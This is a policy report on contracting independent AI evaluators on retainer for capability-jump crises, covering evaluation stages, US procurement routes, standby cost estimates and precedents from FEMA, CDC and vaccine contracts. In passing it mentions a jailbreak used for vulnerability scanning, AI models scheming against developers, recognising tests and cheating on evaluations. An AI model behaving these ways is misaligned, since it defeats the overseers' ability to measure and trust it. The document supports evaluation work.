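# Keeping Independent AI Evaluators and Academic Labs on Retainer for a Crisis

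## Why a government might keep outside AI evaluators on call

A capability jump is a sudden, large rise in what AI systems can do. A developer may report one before it releases a model, or a security agency may notice one in a model that people already use. Officials then have days to decide whether to warn the operators of exposed systems, restrict the model, patch whatever it can now break, or do nothing. The right choice depends on what the model can do, and most of the people able to find that out work outside government. One way to reach them is a retainer, an agreement signed before a crisis that commits an outside group to be available when called.

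In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that the most advanced AI models would outsmart current cybersecurity know-how within months, according to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic then disabled both models for every user, as AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported. Siddiqui (2026), in *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models*, traced the order to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that let users scan software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that the flaw was minor and that rival models such as GPT-5.5 shared it.

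According to Anthropic, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July after nineteen days off the market. A bypassed safeguard is not quite a capability jump, but the dispute similarly depended on whether the model let people do harm that they could not already do with other models on sale. Testing can do much to settle that question.

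### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is an organised test of what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, based on giving it tasks and examining the results. A developer might, for example, report that its model can now break into company networks.

The evaluators start with a question narrow enough to test. "Is it good at hacking?" is too vague, so they might ask whether the AI can take over a well-defended network, starting from an ordinary employee's login and with no human help. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that different kinds of evaluation measure different things and that officials have to interpret each accordingly. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers officials a simple check, which is to compare the claim with what the testers actually tested. Its cautionary example is GPQA, a respected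 set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about AI reasoning.

Next the evaluators establish which version of the model they are testing and which tools it may use, such as a web browser or a command line. A model that is fairly harmless with its safeguards on can be dangerous with them off. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, failed at this step. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem in GPT-5.5 and that its outside testers had confirmed the fix in the launch version. UK AISI could not properly run the tests to verify this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version also miss risks that arise earlier, while the developer is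 using a model internally. After a capability jump, evaluators may therefore need to test a version that has not been released to customers.

To choose tasks for the model, evaluators often start with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a known way of marking them. They also use red teaming, in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and uplift studies, which measure whether people with an AI tool do better at a dangerous activity than people without one. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how models are reaching the maximum score on many recent benchmarks. A test cannot measure further improvement once models get full marks, so evaluators' existing tests are likely to be too easy to measure a jump in capability. Someone who knows the field then has to build harder ones. A guest on a podcast from Lawfare, a US publication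 on law and national security, described a cruder alternative, which is to give an expert the system and see what they can do in ten hours.

As well as setting tasks, evaluators try to draw out a model's full ability, because it may fail if it has poor instructions or too few attempts. In this stage, which they call elicitation, they rewrite prompts, supply better tools and let the model try again. Suppose the model breaks into the test network once in every twenty tries on average. A single run has a 95 per cent chance of missing the ability, whereas the chance that sixty independent runs all miss it is less than 5 per cent (0.95 to the power of 60 is about 0.046). Repetition does not solve the problem of a model that can recognise a test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that evaluators now have to work out how such a model would behave in real use.

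Scoring is easy when a program can check the outcome, such as whether the model retrieved a particular file. Scoring a plan to culture a pathogen takes longer because a biologist has to read it. People also need to review the records of at least some runs, since a model can score high by cheating or low because a tool broke.

The last stage is to judge what these scores imply about the risk real attackers pose to real networks. Officials who act within days will have only a partial answer. UK AISI describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and considers the science too new for one to certify that a system is safe. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues that red teaming and case-by-case audits fall "woefully short" of systematic assessment.

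Computing power alone can do much of the work of evaluating a model. It can rerun existing tests on a new model, repeat the attempts and mark whatever a program can mark. A government that has the model and an up-to-date set of tests could get first scores without calling anybody. It would want outsiders on call for the work that still needs people, which includes choosing the question, designing tasks for abilities that nobody has tested before, directing the elicitation, checking odd results and judging the risk. AI agents can now write much of the code for a new task, but an expert still has to decide whether the task measures the right thing.

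Outside evaluators don't need to carry out every stage of an evaluation themselves. OpenAI sorts its work with external testers into independent evaluations, reviews of its own methods, and probing by subject experts. A review may well be the quickest of these in a crisis, because a developer that reports a jump in capability has presumably run some tests already. The drawback is that the government would be relying on tests the developer designed.

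### Who can do it

A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models or investigates their behaviour and is neither the developer nor a government body. Such organisations are one part of a wider field:

- Government institutes test models, often before release, and mostly advise rather than regulate. An early member of one told Lawfare that its mandate covered guidelines, research and testing. The US institute is CAISI, in the Commerce Department, and the British one is UK AISI.
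- Independent evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that builds standard tests of whether AI systems pose genuine safety risks, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, meaning AI models covertly subverting their developers.
- Companies that develop AI test their own models, and large technology firms and startups employ security specialists with some of the same skills.
- University groups bring deep theoretical knowledge, for example of how to attack a model or interpret its inner workings.
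- Federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) are US research bodies that outside organisations run for a government sponsor, with limits on other work. RAND and MITRE both run such centres.

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) tried to map this field for the United States in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025). It found that the vast majority of what it calls AI security talent works outside government. LawAI relied on interviews and public information, and counted only US citizens, the only people who can get security clearances. It calls any map of the outside experts a best guess. No central list exists, and agencies often cannot tell which specialists other agencies have. The general finding is hard to doubt, but there is no reliable figure for the share of talent outside government.

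The finding also supports retainers less than it first appears to, because the pool of outside experts is large but far fewer of them could act as independent judges. LawAI places the highest concentration of experts in private companies, above all the frontier developers, and Fortune (2026) made the same observation in an article in favour of independent verification. An employee of the company that reported the jump cannot judge it independently, and a developer is unlikely to want to open its newest model to a competitor's staff.

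### Permanent staff, emergency hiring and a reserve corps

LawAI considers permanent staff important but argues that a government cannot rely on them alone. Keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at competitive salaries would cost too much, and federal pay ceilings probably rule it out anyway, since leading researchers can earn seven or even eight figures a year and government pay is capped at six. AI also changes so fast that people working at the frontier tend to have the most current knowledge. LawAI uses the term "surge capacity" for outside experts whom a government can bring in at short notice. The government can change the mix of skills as threats change, and with preparation it can bring in these experts faster than it could recruit permanent staff.

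The cost argument is weaker for a capability jump than for the emergencies LawAI had in mind. LawAI's seven scenarios include a hidden backdoor in the AI that defends the power grid and an espionage program that escapes onto the open internet, and it sorts the experts such crises would need into eight groups. Assessing a new model draws mainly on one group, the people who evaluate and red-team models, together with specialists in whatever field the jump concerns. A government could conceivably keep a core team of evaluators on salary, but covering every field would be harder. LawAI's interviewees described people with world-class knowledge of both AI and a second domain, such as biology or cybersecurity, as exceedingly rare, and nobody can predict which domain the next jump will involve.

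The retainer competes with three other ways of having experts at hand. The timings here are LawAI's, for the United States.

| | Before the crisis | Once it starts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | The government pays a team all year | The team begins at once | Pay limits, and gaps in rare specialisms |
| Emergency hiring | Nothing | Even the faster hiring routes average three to six months | Experts arrive too late |
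| Reserve corps | A government office recruits, clears and trains individuals, who keep their usual jobs | Individuals serve as temporary government employees, for up to 130 days a year | It needs a new office and new money, and employers may resist releasing people |
| Retainer | The government agrees terms with organisations and clears their staff | An existing team begins work | The team may be busy, or unable to reach the model |

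Security clearances make emergency hiring even less practical. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months, often closer to a year or more. A reserve corps or a retainer lets the government complete these clearances before a crisis.

Between those two, LawAI leans towards the reserve corps, the only one of its proposals that it thinks might be enough by itself. This is partly because one office could share out experts among agencies that would otherwise compete for them, and could run regular joint exercises. However, former officials told LawAI that civilian reserves are especially prone to coordination failures, since their members come from different institutions and have seldom worked together. An organisation on retainer has an advantage here because its staff already know one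 another and bring their own tests and software. Contractors' employees are also generally not subject to the conflict-of-interest rules that can discourage technology workers with shares in their employers from joining the government, even briefly.

A retainer cannot fully replace permanent staff, though. Under US rules, contractors can gather information and give advice, but only officials can exercise government discretion. Federal guidance also requires agencies to keep enough in-house expertise to evaluate a contractor's work, so some staff must be able to understand the evaluators' findings and disagree with them.

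### What a retainer has to deliver

A retainer is useful only if it is quick to activate, gives evaluators access to the model, produces findings that can be trusted, and adds people who would otherwise be absent.

Activation runs from the government's call to the first finding, so signing a contract is only the start. Evaluators are used to longer schedules than a crisis allows. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan for six of its staff to work inside OpenAI for four months. After a capability jump, a similar team would have to produce something usable in days, which probably means agreeing beforehand on what a rough first answer should contain.

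A contract between a government and an evaluator does not bind the developer, so even an evaluator who is available within the hour may be unable to run the model. Axios pointed out that safety testing still depends on companies cooperating voluntarily.

Trust in evaluators depends on both technical and political factors. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the technical point that evaluators can have access and still produce inconclusive results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the work may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their findings don't influence decisions. On the political side, Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the field's independence as well as its science. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, described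 attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Even a well-tested finding is of little use to an official with two days to decide if half the government immediately dismisses it.

The easiest condition to overlook is that a retainer must add capacity, meaning evaluation work that the same people would not otherwise have done. Evaluators follow new models closely and would want to test a startling one even if no government asked. If METR's staff would have dropped their other projects to examine it anyway, a retainer might get officials the results sooner, but it would not produce more testing.

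## How the contract would work and how much time it saves

Before an outside evaluator can run tests for a government, an agency has to find a legal way to buy the work, agree on a price and arrange clearances for anyone who will see classified material. LawAI reviewed the ways a US agency can do this, which differ mainly in how much of this preparation the agency can finish before a crisis. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, is also being completely rewritten. The rewrite began in April 2025 and was still unfinished a year later, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors.

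### The routes to a contract

An agency that has prepared nothing can still buy in a hurry. Federal rules normally require open competition, but a contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, may skip it in a case of "unusual and compelling urgency". The agency then doesn't have to advertise the work, the supplier doesn't have to complete the usual registration, and a rival's formal complaint no longer suspends the contract. The exception applies even without a declared emergency. But officials have to work out whom to call, what to ask for and what to pay during the crisis, and nobody has started on the evaluators' clearances. LawAI gives no estimate of how long an urgent purchase takes, and it warns that the remaining requirements could still slow one down.

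Agencies can also redirect people who already work for them under contract. One expert told LawAI that many government contracts, especially in intelligence, let the agency change the work if its mission demands it. This may be the fastest route, because these people already have clearances, know the agency's systems and are funded. But it depends on which skills agencies have already bought for other reasons. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, runs Alliant 2, a contract that covers AI and is open across government. Its suppliers, which include IBM, mostly modernise computer systems and strengthen routine cybersecurity, and LawAI doubts that such contracts provide the right skills. It recommends that agencies list the AI specialists on their existing contracts, check which contracts allow redirection and write a crisis clause into new ones.

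A framework contract settles the terms and suppliers in advance but leaves open how much work will be ordered and when. The US form, indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity (IDIQ), commits the government only to a preset minimum. When work comes up, the agency issues a task order, and if several suppliers hold the contract, they compete for it. LawAI says setting up an IDIQ takes several months or more. Its interviewees thought an order under an existing one takes weeks, or one to two months at the upper end. Competition probably accounts for much of that time, since contracting officers generally have to give every supplier on the contract a fair chance at each order unless an exemption applies, as GAO explains. Competition may achieve little in AI evaluation, because a handful of organisations dominate some specialisms.

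The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, has set up a similar arrangement for chemical and biological risks, which gives rare real data on how long the process takes. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), published on 22 April 2025, asked for suppliers to help assess frontier models "on an as needed basis". NIST amended the notice several times and was still waiting for quotations in mid-June. On 14 August, 114 days after the announcement, it signed agreements with five organisations, including Battelle, Deloitte and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, under simplified purchasing procedures. SecureBio's first order, worth about $332,000, took effect 64 days later, on 17 October, according to Federal Compass' contract database entry *AI Assessing Chemical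 and Biological Capabilities BOA*. NIST may not have needed anything sooner, so the 64 days do not measure how fast it could have ordered.

NIST used basic ordering agreements, which are less binding than an IDIQ. They set out the terms for future purchases, but neither side has any obligation until the government places an order and the supplier accepts it.

Other transaction agreements are not governed by the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Agencies that Congress has authorized to use them negotiate nearly all the terms with their partners. One agreement can cover a consortium of companies, nonprofits and universities, which would suit AI evaluation. But drafting the terms can take longer than awarding an ordinary contract, so an agency would need to finish before the crisis. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also describes unresolved questions about where a losing bidder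 can challenge an award. The larger obstacle is that these agreements are for research and prototypes. LawAI thinks an agency probably could not use one just to bring in AI experts. An agreement to be on call would not qualify as research, though developing a test for an ability that nobody has measured might.

CAISI probably could not sign one anyway. The statute, the U.S. Code's *Additional authorities*, gives the Commerce Department the power only for its responsibilities "under this chapter", and the chapter is about semiconductors. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025) described the department's plans to fund chip research this way. MITRE's *Agencies Authorized to Use OT's* lists Commerce as having the authority and notes no restrictions. LawAI counts Commerce among the agencies that lack it, which is slightly too strong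 in general but correct for testing AI models. A bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would let the commerce secretary study what extra authority the centre should have, but would not grant any.

Other departments are better placed. The Pentagon and the Energy Department both have other transaction authority, and the Energy Department could use it more, according to EFI Foundation's *The Untapped Benefits of DOE's Other Transaction Authority* (2026). LawAI also lists the Department of Homeland Security, but GAO reports that its authority lapsed in October 2024.

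The remaining route is the zero-hour arrangement, which LawAI presents as a way to have experts "on retainer". The agency contracts experts and gets them cleared ahead of time, they carry on with their usual jobs, and they bill only for the hours they work once called. This is more a way of using a contract than a separate type, since an agency could build it into a framework contract. FEMA, the US disaster agency, awards similar advance contracts, and any agency that can sign a services contract could probably do the same for evaluators.

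For evaluators, the most important distinction is whether the contract pays them to wait. A zero-hour contract gets the paperwork done early, but only paid standby reserves people. A team that earns nothing while it waits has to take other work, and it may be halfway through testing a developer's next model when the government calls. It can then decline or send whoever is free. LawAI itself expects that outside organisations may resist lending their staff in a crisis, because that is when they most need them.

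### What governments buy now

Nearly all the arrangements on public record are for planned work. Signature Science (2025), another of the five suppliers on NIST's chemical and biological agreements, says CAISI will issue task orders under a $3 million ceiling. The company offers red teaming and laboratory uplift studies. Neither it nor the award notice mentions payment for being available. The first year of the agreements ran to August 2026, with options for four more. These agreements are the closest thing governments have signed to a retainer for AI evaluators, since the suppliers are already chosen and some of them do the work a capability jump would require.

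For cybersecurity, NIST used an existing framework contract. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists a September 2025 task order for a company called Analygence to write tasks that test the cyber abilities of frontier models. The order is worth up to $2.1 million over a year, drew two bids and pays by the hour for an estimated 13 staff. In February 2026 NIST gave MITRE an order worth up to $1.8 million without competition, and HigherGov records the reason as a belief that only one company could provide the service.

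The Pentagon has worked on a larger scale. In February 2021 its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked for bids on several blanket purchase agreements for AI testing, with a ceiling of more than $249 million. These agreements set terms and prices for repeat purchases but are not contracts themselves. Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* reported that they would support "the entire U.S. government". But the centre's purpose was to prepare military units to adopt AI. A supplier who can check that an image classifier works well enough to deploy may not know how to test whether a new model can hack into a bank.

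AI Talent 2.0 is a set of five-year agreements that any part of the Defense Department can use to order AI staff. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) set up the agreements and explains them in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Talent 2.0 Basic Ordering Agreement (BOA) Ordering Guide* (2025). All the suppliers are small businesses, which under US rules must be for-profit, so a nonprofit such as METR cannot be one. Suppliers must compete for every order, and the government promises no minimum amount of work. Each supplier can decline to bid only a limited number of times a year, unless it has an accepted conflict of interest. This limit would be worth copying in a retainer because it prevents suppliers from staying on the list indefinitely while ignoring every request.

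CAISI also has research agreements, under which the government and an outside organisation do joint work. NIST lists one with the nonprofit OpenMined. Another, with the testing company Scale AI, dates from February 2025 and produced its first benchmark in October 2026, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. (The extra S comes from CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Twenty months is too long to wait in an emergency, but a benchmark that already exists might be useful in one. Scale keeps this benchmark's 600 chemistry questions private so that models cannot learn the answers. A government that holds such a test can run it on a new model without calling anyone, at least until models start getting full marks.

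In 2025 the European AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, also invited bids for technical help with AI safety. This too was planned work, divided into separate lots for risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

As of December 2026, no published contract or tender shows a government paying AI evaluators to stand by, though a classified one could exist. Public evidence shows that governments have bought tests, staff hours and the right to place orders.

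### From the call to the first test

Clearances can take longer than contracts, and the highest level can take a year or more. An interim clearance can shorten the wait by several months, but some agencies restrict its holders so heavily that it is of little use. Moving a clearance from one agency to another can add weeks or months, and one expert told LawAI that contractors can have even more trouble with this than employees. A team doesn't need a clearance to test a model on public sale unless the test relies on classified knowledge, such as whether a weapon design that the model produced would work.

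Clearing evaluators in advance costs the government more than $5,000 per new Top Secret clearance, and a clearance can lapse before anyone needs it. A contractor who has had no access to classified information for more than 24 months needs a new clearance, so an evaluator on a zero-hour arrangement who goes more than two years without being called could lack one when a crisis comes.

Here is how long the steps would take under three levels of preparation. The figures come from LawAI, NIST's agreements and the Pentagon's guide, except those marked as assumptions.

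| Step | No agreement | Framework contract, ordinary task order | Pre-priced order and paid standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a contract | Several months or more (NIST took 114 days) | Done beforehand | Done beforehand |
| Place the order | Included above | Weeks, or up to two months (58 days in the Pentagon's guide) | Same day (assumption) |
| Clear the staff | Several months to over a year | Done beforehand | Done beforehand |
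| Free the staff | Unknown | Unknown | One day (assumption) |
| First test | After about four months at best | After three weeks to two months | On the second day |

The urgency exception could shorten the times in the no-agreement column, perhaps by a great deal if the work needs no clearance. In all three cases, the last row holds only if the evaluators can access the model, which a contract with the government does not guarantee.

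The framework contract saves months, but it is still too slow for a crisis that lasts days. In CDAO's guide, an AI Talent order takes 58 days: 14 to prepare the request, 30 for suppliers to respond, 7 to evaluate their proposals and 7 to make the award. Suppose an agency had started such an order on 12 June 2026, the day the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The request would have been just about ready to send on 26 June, when the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but the award would not have come until 9 August.

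The June dispute concerned models that Anthropic hosted. If the jump comes in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the government also needs somewhere to run it. CAISI started looking for a supplier in February 2026. In *AI Model Hosting and Inference*, NIST anticipated an award by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. Hansen reported in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that the agency wanted companies able to set up newly released models quickly. Evaluators who arrive within a day could not start testing such a model if the computing contract took four months.

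### Clauses for a crisis measured in days

A task order does not have to take weeks to issue. Most of the time goes to describing the work, collecting offers and comparing them, and an agency can do all three in advance.

When the agency signs the framework contract, it would also agree on a standard job, for example ten days' work by a team of six on one model, with cybersecurity and biology versions each at a set price. Suppliers would compete at that point, and the agency would rank them for each version. In a crisis, the contracting officer would fill in the model's name and send the order to the highest-ranked team that is free. Federal law already lists urgency among the grounds for skipping competition on a single order, but relying on that means writing a justification during the crisis. The Pentagon's guide warns that the availability of funds can delay its timetable, so the agency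 should set aside enough money for at least one activation each year.

The contract should also specify who can activate it and on what grounds. "A national security emergency" is too vague, because officials could spend the first two days arguing about whether they are in one. It would be quicker to let one named official activate the contract after any of a few events, such as a developer reporting that a model has crossed a danger threshold the developer had set. The bar for activation can be low, because a false alarm costs only the price of one evaluation.

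Setting response times in the contract lets the government enforce a supplier's availability. The contract might require a call back within two hours, named people at work within 24 hours and a rough first finding within three days, with a lower fee if the supplier misses any of these. Few organisations would sign that under a zero-hour arrangement, because they could be penalised for being busy without being paid to stay free. In practice, the government would have to pay for standby to get a guaranteed response time.

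Then the two sides have to practise. LawAI suggests exercises about twice a year for its proposed reserve corps, and it considers joint drills harder to organise with contractors. The simplest solution is to buy the drills as small task orders under the same contract. In a drill, the agency would activate the team without warning and have it test a model that is already on sale. They could then find problems before a real crisis, such as an expired account or the absence of the official who can sign. If the work in the drill genuinely requires classified material, it should also help keep clearances active.

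### When paid standby is worth the money

A government can estimate whether standby pays with four quantities: the annual fee (F), the chance of an activation in any one year (p), the number of days that the arrangement saves each time (D), and the value of having a finding one day earlier (V). The fee is worth paying if

F < p × D × V

and the break-even value of a day is F ÷ (p × D).

Paid standby would save a lot of time compared with having no agreement, but a zero-hour arrangement with pre-priced orders would save most of that time for far less money. The days saved by standby should therefore be counted against the zero-hour arrangement, so the example below treats standby as an addition to it.

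All the inputs are assumptions. People start work on day 30 under an ordinary task order, on day 8 under a zero-hour arrangement with pre-priced orders, and on day 1 under paid standby. The zero-hour team starts on day 8 because the paperwork takes a day and the team needs a week to put down its other projects. The government activates the contract once every five years on average, so p is 0.2. Clearances, legal work and drills cost $100,000 a year. Analygence's order is a rough guide to staff costs, at $2.1 million for 13 people, or about $160,000 each. Paying six people to stay idle would then cost about $1 million a year. An on-call fee, under which they do other work but must drop it when called, might be a quarter of that.

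| | Zero-hour arrangement with pre-priced orders | Adding an on-call fee | Adding a fully idle team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $100,000 | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Days saved per activation | 22 | 7 | 7 |
| Expected days saved per year | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Break-even value of one day | $23,000 | $179,000 | $714,000 |

If a wrong decision about a model costs the country $5 million a day, and the evaluators' finding has a one-in-ten chance of changing that decision, each day saved is worth $500,000. The zero-hour arrangement and the on-call fee both cost well under that per day saved, but the idle team costs more. If an activation were likely every other year, the idle team would break even at $286,000 per day saved, so it would be worth funding too. Frontier evaluators probably cost more than Analygence's staff, which would push the standby figures back up.

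The formula can be badly misleading because it treats every day as equally valuable. If officials have to decide by day three, moving the first test from day 30 to day 8 gains them nothing, because both dates are too late. Only the further seven days that standby saves would help them. A government that expects to have a few weeks should buy the paperwork and perhaps nothing more. If it expects to have only days, a zero-hour arrangement will help little unless the team happens to be free.

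### Decisions that stay with officials

US rules treat the decision to restrict a model as "inherently governmental", so an official has to make it, however quickly the evaluators work. An evaluator can report that a model took over the test network in three runs out of sixty, explain how, and recommend restricting the model. When the agency draws up the work, it has to confirm in writing that it is not handing over any function reserved for officials. AI Talent 2.0 excludes such functions and has a worksheet for checking. An agency also cannot direct the evaluators as if they were its own employees without a personal services contract and specific permission from Congress.

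LawAI thinks that most crisis work by AI experts would be permitted, but close to the limit of what contractors may do. Work so close to a government decision gives the agency extra duties. It must keep staff who can assess the work and set up a process in advance for overseeing the contractor's judgements, with final approval by an official where necessary. The rules are meant to prevent contractors from becoming the real decision-makers because no official is able to question them. This danger is serious after a capability jump, when an official with two days, one report and no technical staff will almost certainly do whatever the report recommends.

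Suppliers have their own reasons to want a clear division between their work and the government's. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself.

CAISI is the obvious place for the in-house expertise. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reported that it was looking for experts through federal hiring, guest researcher posts and work with nonprofits. But the people who understand the findings also have to be close to the officials who decide. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the centre has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence, and that it played only a peripheral part in the restrictions on Mythos and Fable. If the next decision is made the same way, evaluators on retainer could deliver a sound finding to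 CAISI within three days and still not affect the decision. The contract can reduce that risk by naming the decision-maker's office as a recipient of the first finding and requiring someone from that office to take part in the drills.

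## What standby contracts have delivered in other emergencies

For decades, governments have signed contracts in advance for other kinds of emergencies, and auditors or congressional investigators later examined how several of these contracts performed. The results are mixed. One contractor started clearing debris within 48 hours of a disaster, but a delivery deadline for roof tarps did not bind the suppliers, and a factory that the US government paid to have ready ruined hundreds of millions of vaccine doses.

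### Disaster supplies and debris removal

In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, Congress required FEMA to sign contracts in advance for the things disaster survivors need immediately. By June 2018, FEMA had these contracts, mostly framework contracts, for 56 kinds of goods and services. The US Army Corps of Engineers holds similar contracts for debris removal, temporary roofing and temporary power.

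Three hurricanes and the California wildfires tested these arrangements in 2017. GAO's *2017 Disaster Contracting* (2018) found that the two agencies committed about $4.5 billion through advance contracts, or 56 per cent of all the contract money they committed to the response. Most of it went to services, but the failures GAO describes in most detail involved goods.

The worst of these contracts were for tarps to cover damaged roofs. In 2014 FEMA signed framework contracts with three small businesses, then added an expectation that they would deliver up to 150,000 tarps within 96 hours of an emergency order. But FEMA had not asked the firms to store any tarps for it, so the deadline did not bind them. In 2017 it had to find new suppliers midway through hurricane season. It signed with two, and neither delivered what it needed. FEMA ended one contract because of a tarp shortage and halted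 the other over doubts about whether the tarps met its specifications. A 24-hour response time in an evaluator's contract would not be binding either if nobody paid to keep the team free.

FEMA also seems to have misjudged who was available. Its files listed the three original firms as being at capacity, yet one later took orders for tarps after Hurricane Maria, and another bid for the emergency work. An agency with evaluators on retainer could easily avoid this by asking them every week how many people they could send.

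Hurricane Harvey used up suppliers' capacity to provide meals with specific nutritional requirements, so when Maria struck a few weeks later, FEMA loosened the requirements and held a new competition. Two of the existing suppliers won contracts, at different prices from those already agreed.

FEMA staff had little guidance on how to use advance contracts. Several officials told GAO that they had to try one before signing a new contract, but GAO found no such rule in FEMA's 2007 strategy or its desk guide. The training material listed some of the advance contracts without explaining when to use them.

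Some of the contracts were also out of date. In 2010 FEMA's leaders recommended changing the requirements for housing and caring for survivors. The agency could not make the changes before the contracts expired in 2014, partly because it was short of staff, so it kept extending the old contracts until replacements arrived in May 2018. It therefore went through the 2017 hurricanes with requirements its leaders had wanted to change for seven years. Contract requirements for AI evaluation written seven years ago would be of no use today.

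FEMA's existing contracts mostly did not fit the COVID-19 emergency. Currie (2020), a GAO director, told Congress in *COVID-19* that about $1.4 billion of the $1.6 billion FEMA had committed by the end of May 2020 was on new contracts. For the first time, the president had declared major disasters in every state at once. Across the whole government, GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2020) counted $11.7 billion on new contracts and $6.1 billion on existing ones. Agencies bought drugs mostly through existing contracts but needed new ones for most of the other leading purchases, including ventilators and masks. They had awarded 72 per cent of the money on existing contracts through competition, but only 34 per cent of the money on new ones.

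Preparing early seems to preserve competition, but only for the needs that officials foresaw. An agency preparing for an AI crisis therefore has reason to cover several fields in one contract, even if biology or cybersecurity looks like the obvious risk at signing.

Debris removal is a closer match for AI evaluation, because very few companies in the country can provide it after a major disaster. GAO's *Disaster Contracting* (2026) draws on interviews with officials from 16 state, local and tribal governments, six of which had signed advance contracts for debris removal. Five of the six named speed as the greatest benefit, and one described a contractor starting within 48 hours. Four of them also said contractors' capacity was a problem. After Hurricane Helene in September 2024, the volume of debris quickly overwhelmed one state's contractors.

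Another state had agreed on prices with its contractors in advance, but after Helene they left to work for a second state that offered more per cubic yard. The first state's contract had evidently fixed the price without securing the workers. An AI developer or a richer government could similarly outbid an agency for its evaluators during a capability jump.

Paid standby might have prevented that, but some governments cannot buy it. Officials from three of the ten governments without advance contracts told GAO that they could not pay a base fee that a contractor would keep even if its services were never used. Two of them believed that their state's laws prohibited contracts they were not certain to use. The officials who had advance contracts thought the benefits outweighed the problems, though they were judging their own decision.

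### Laboratories for outbreak testing

During the 2016 Zika outbreak, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the country had too little laboratory capacity. It then set up formal partnerships with large commercial laboratories, including a memorandum of understanding with their trade association. But CDC had no contracts for manufacturing test kits when COVID-19 arrived, according to a report described in CLN's *Federal Insider*.

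In September 2024, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) signed five-year framework contracts with Aegis, ARUP, Ginkgo Bioworks, Labcorp and Quest. CDC's *Strengthening Response to Public Health Threats through Expanded Laboratory Testing* (2024) explains that the agency can call on these laboratories when a new pathogen appears. They should be able to run 10,000 tests a week at the start of a response and more than 100,000 a week soon after.

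Laboratories cannot test for a disease until somebody has developed and validated the test, so CDC bought some of that work immediately. GovConWire, a trade publication, reported that the contracts are worth up to $118 million and that four of the five laboratories received first orders for work on a test for H5 influenza, the group that includes the current bird flu. The award notice, *Test Surge and Data Sharing Multiple Award Indefinite Delivery Indefinite Quantity* (2024), lists Quest's order at $325,072, less than 0.3 per cent of the ceiling. CDC has also agreed to pay Quest to keep equipment and chemical supplies ready, according to the laboratory magazine CLP.

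CDC's arrangement is a useful middle course between a zero-hour arrangement and paid standby. CDC pays for what takes longest to prepare, but its announcement doesn't mention paying laboratory staff to sit idle. An AI agency could similarly pay evaluators to build difficult new tests and keep their software working with the latest models, so that a team called from other work would have tools ready to use.

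The contracts also have an everyday use, since the same laboratories send CDC data on more than 200 diseases and other conditions. CDC says each of its programmes used to have separate contracts for its own pathogen, whereas the new ones cover whichever pathogen comes next. Regular use should reveal a broken data link long before an outbreak, but it doesn't replace a drill. The testing volumes are targets, and CDC's announcement gives no results from an exercise or a real surge. In a large outbreak, hospitals and state health departments would probably want the same machines.

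### A vaccine factory that was not ready

The US government paid for COVID-19 vaccine manufacturing capacity before it had doses to make. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Emergent BioSolutions, which had a factory in Baltimore, received a $628 million contract to increase manufacturing capacity. According to GAO, the company was among the ten largest recipients of federal pandemic contracts by June 2020.

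The government got access to the factory, but the factory could not reliably make usable vaccine. In May 2022, a joint staff report from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis and the House oversight committee found that poor quality control had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses. By August, the Select Subcommittee (2022) had counted another 135 million rejected doses, bringing the total to 525 million. The government ended Emergent's contract in 2021, after paying the company $330 million, according to AP's *House panel alleges cover-up by contract vaccine maker*.

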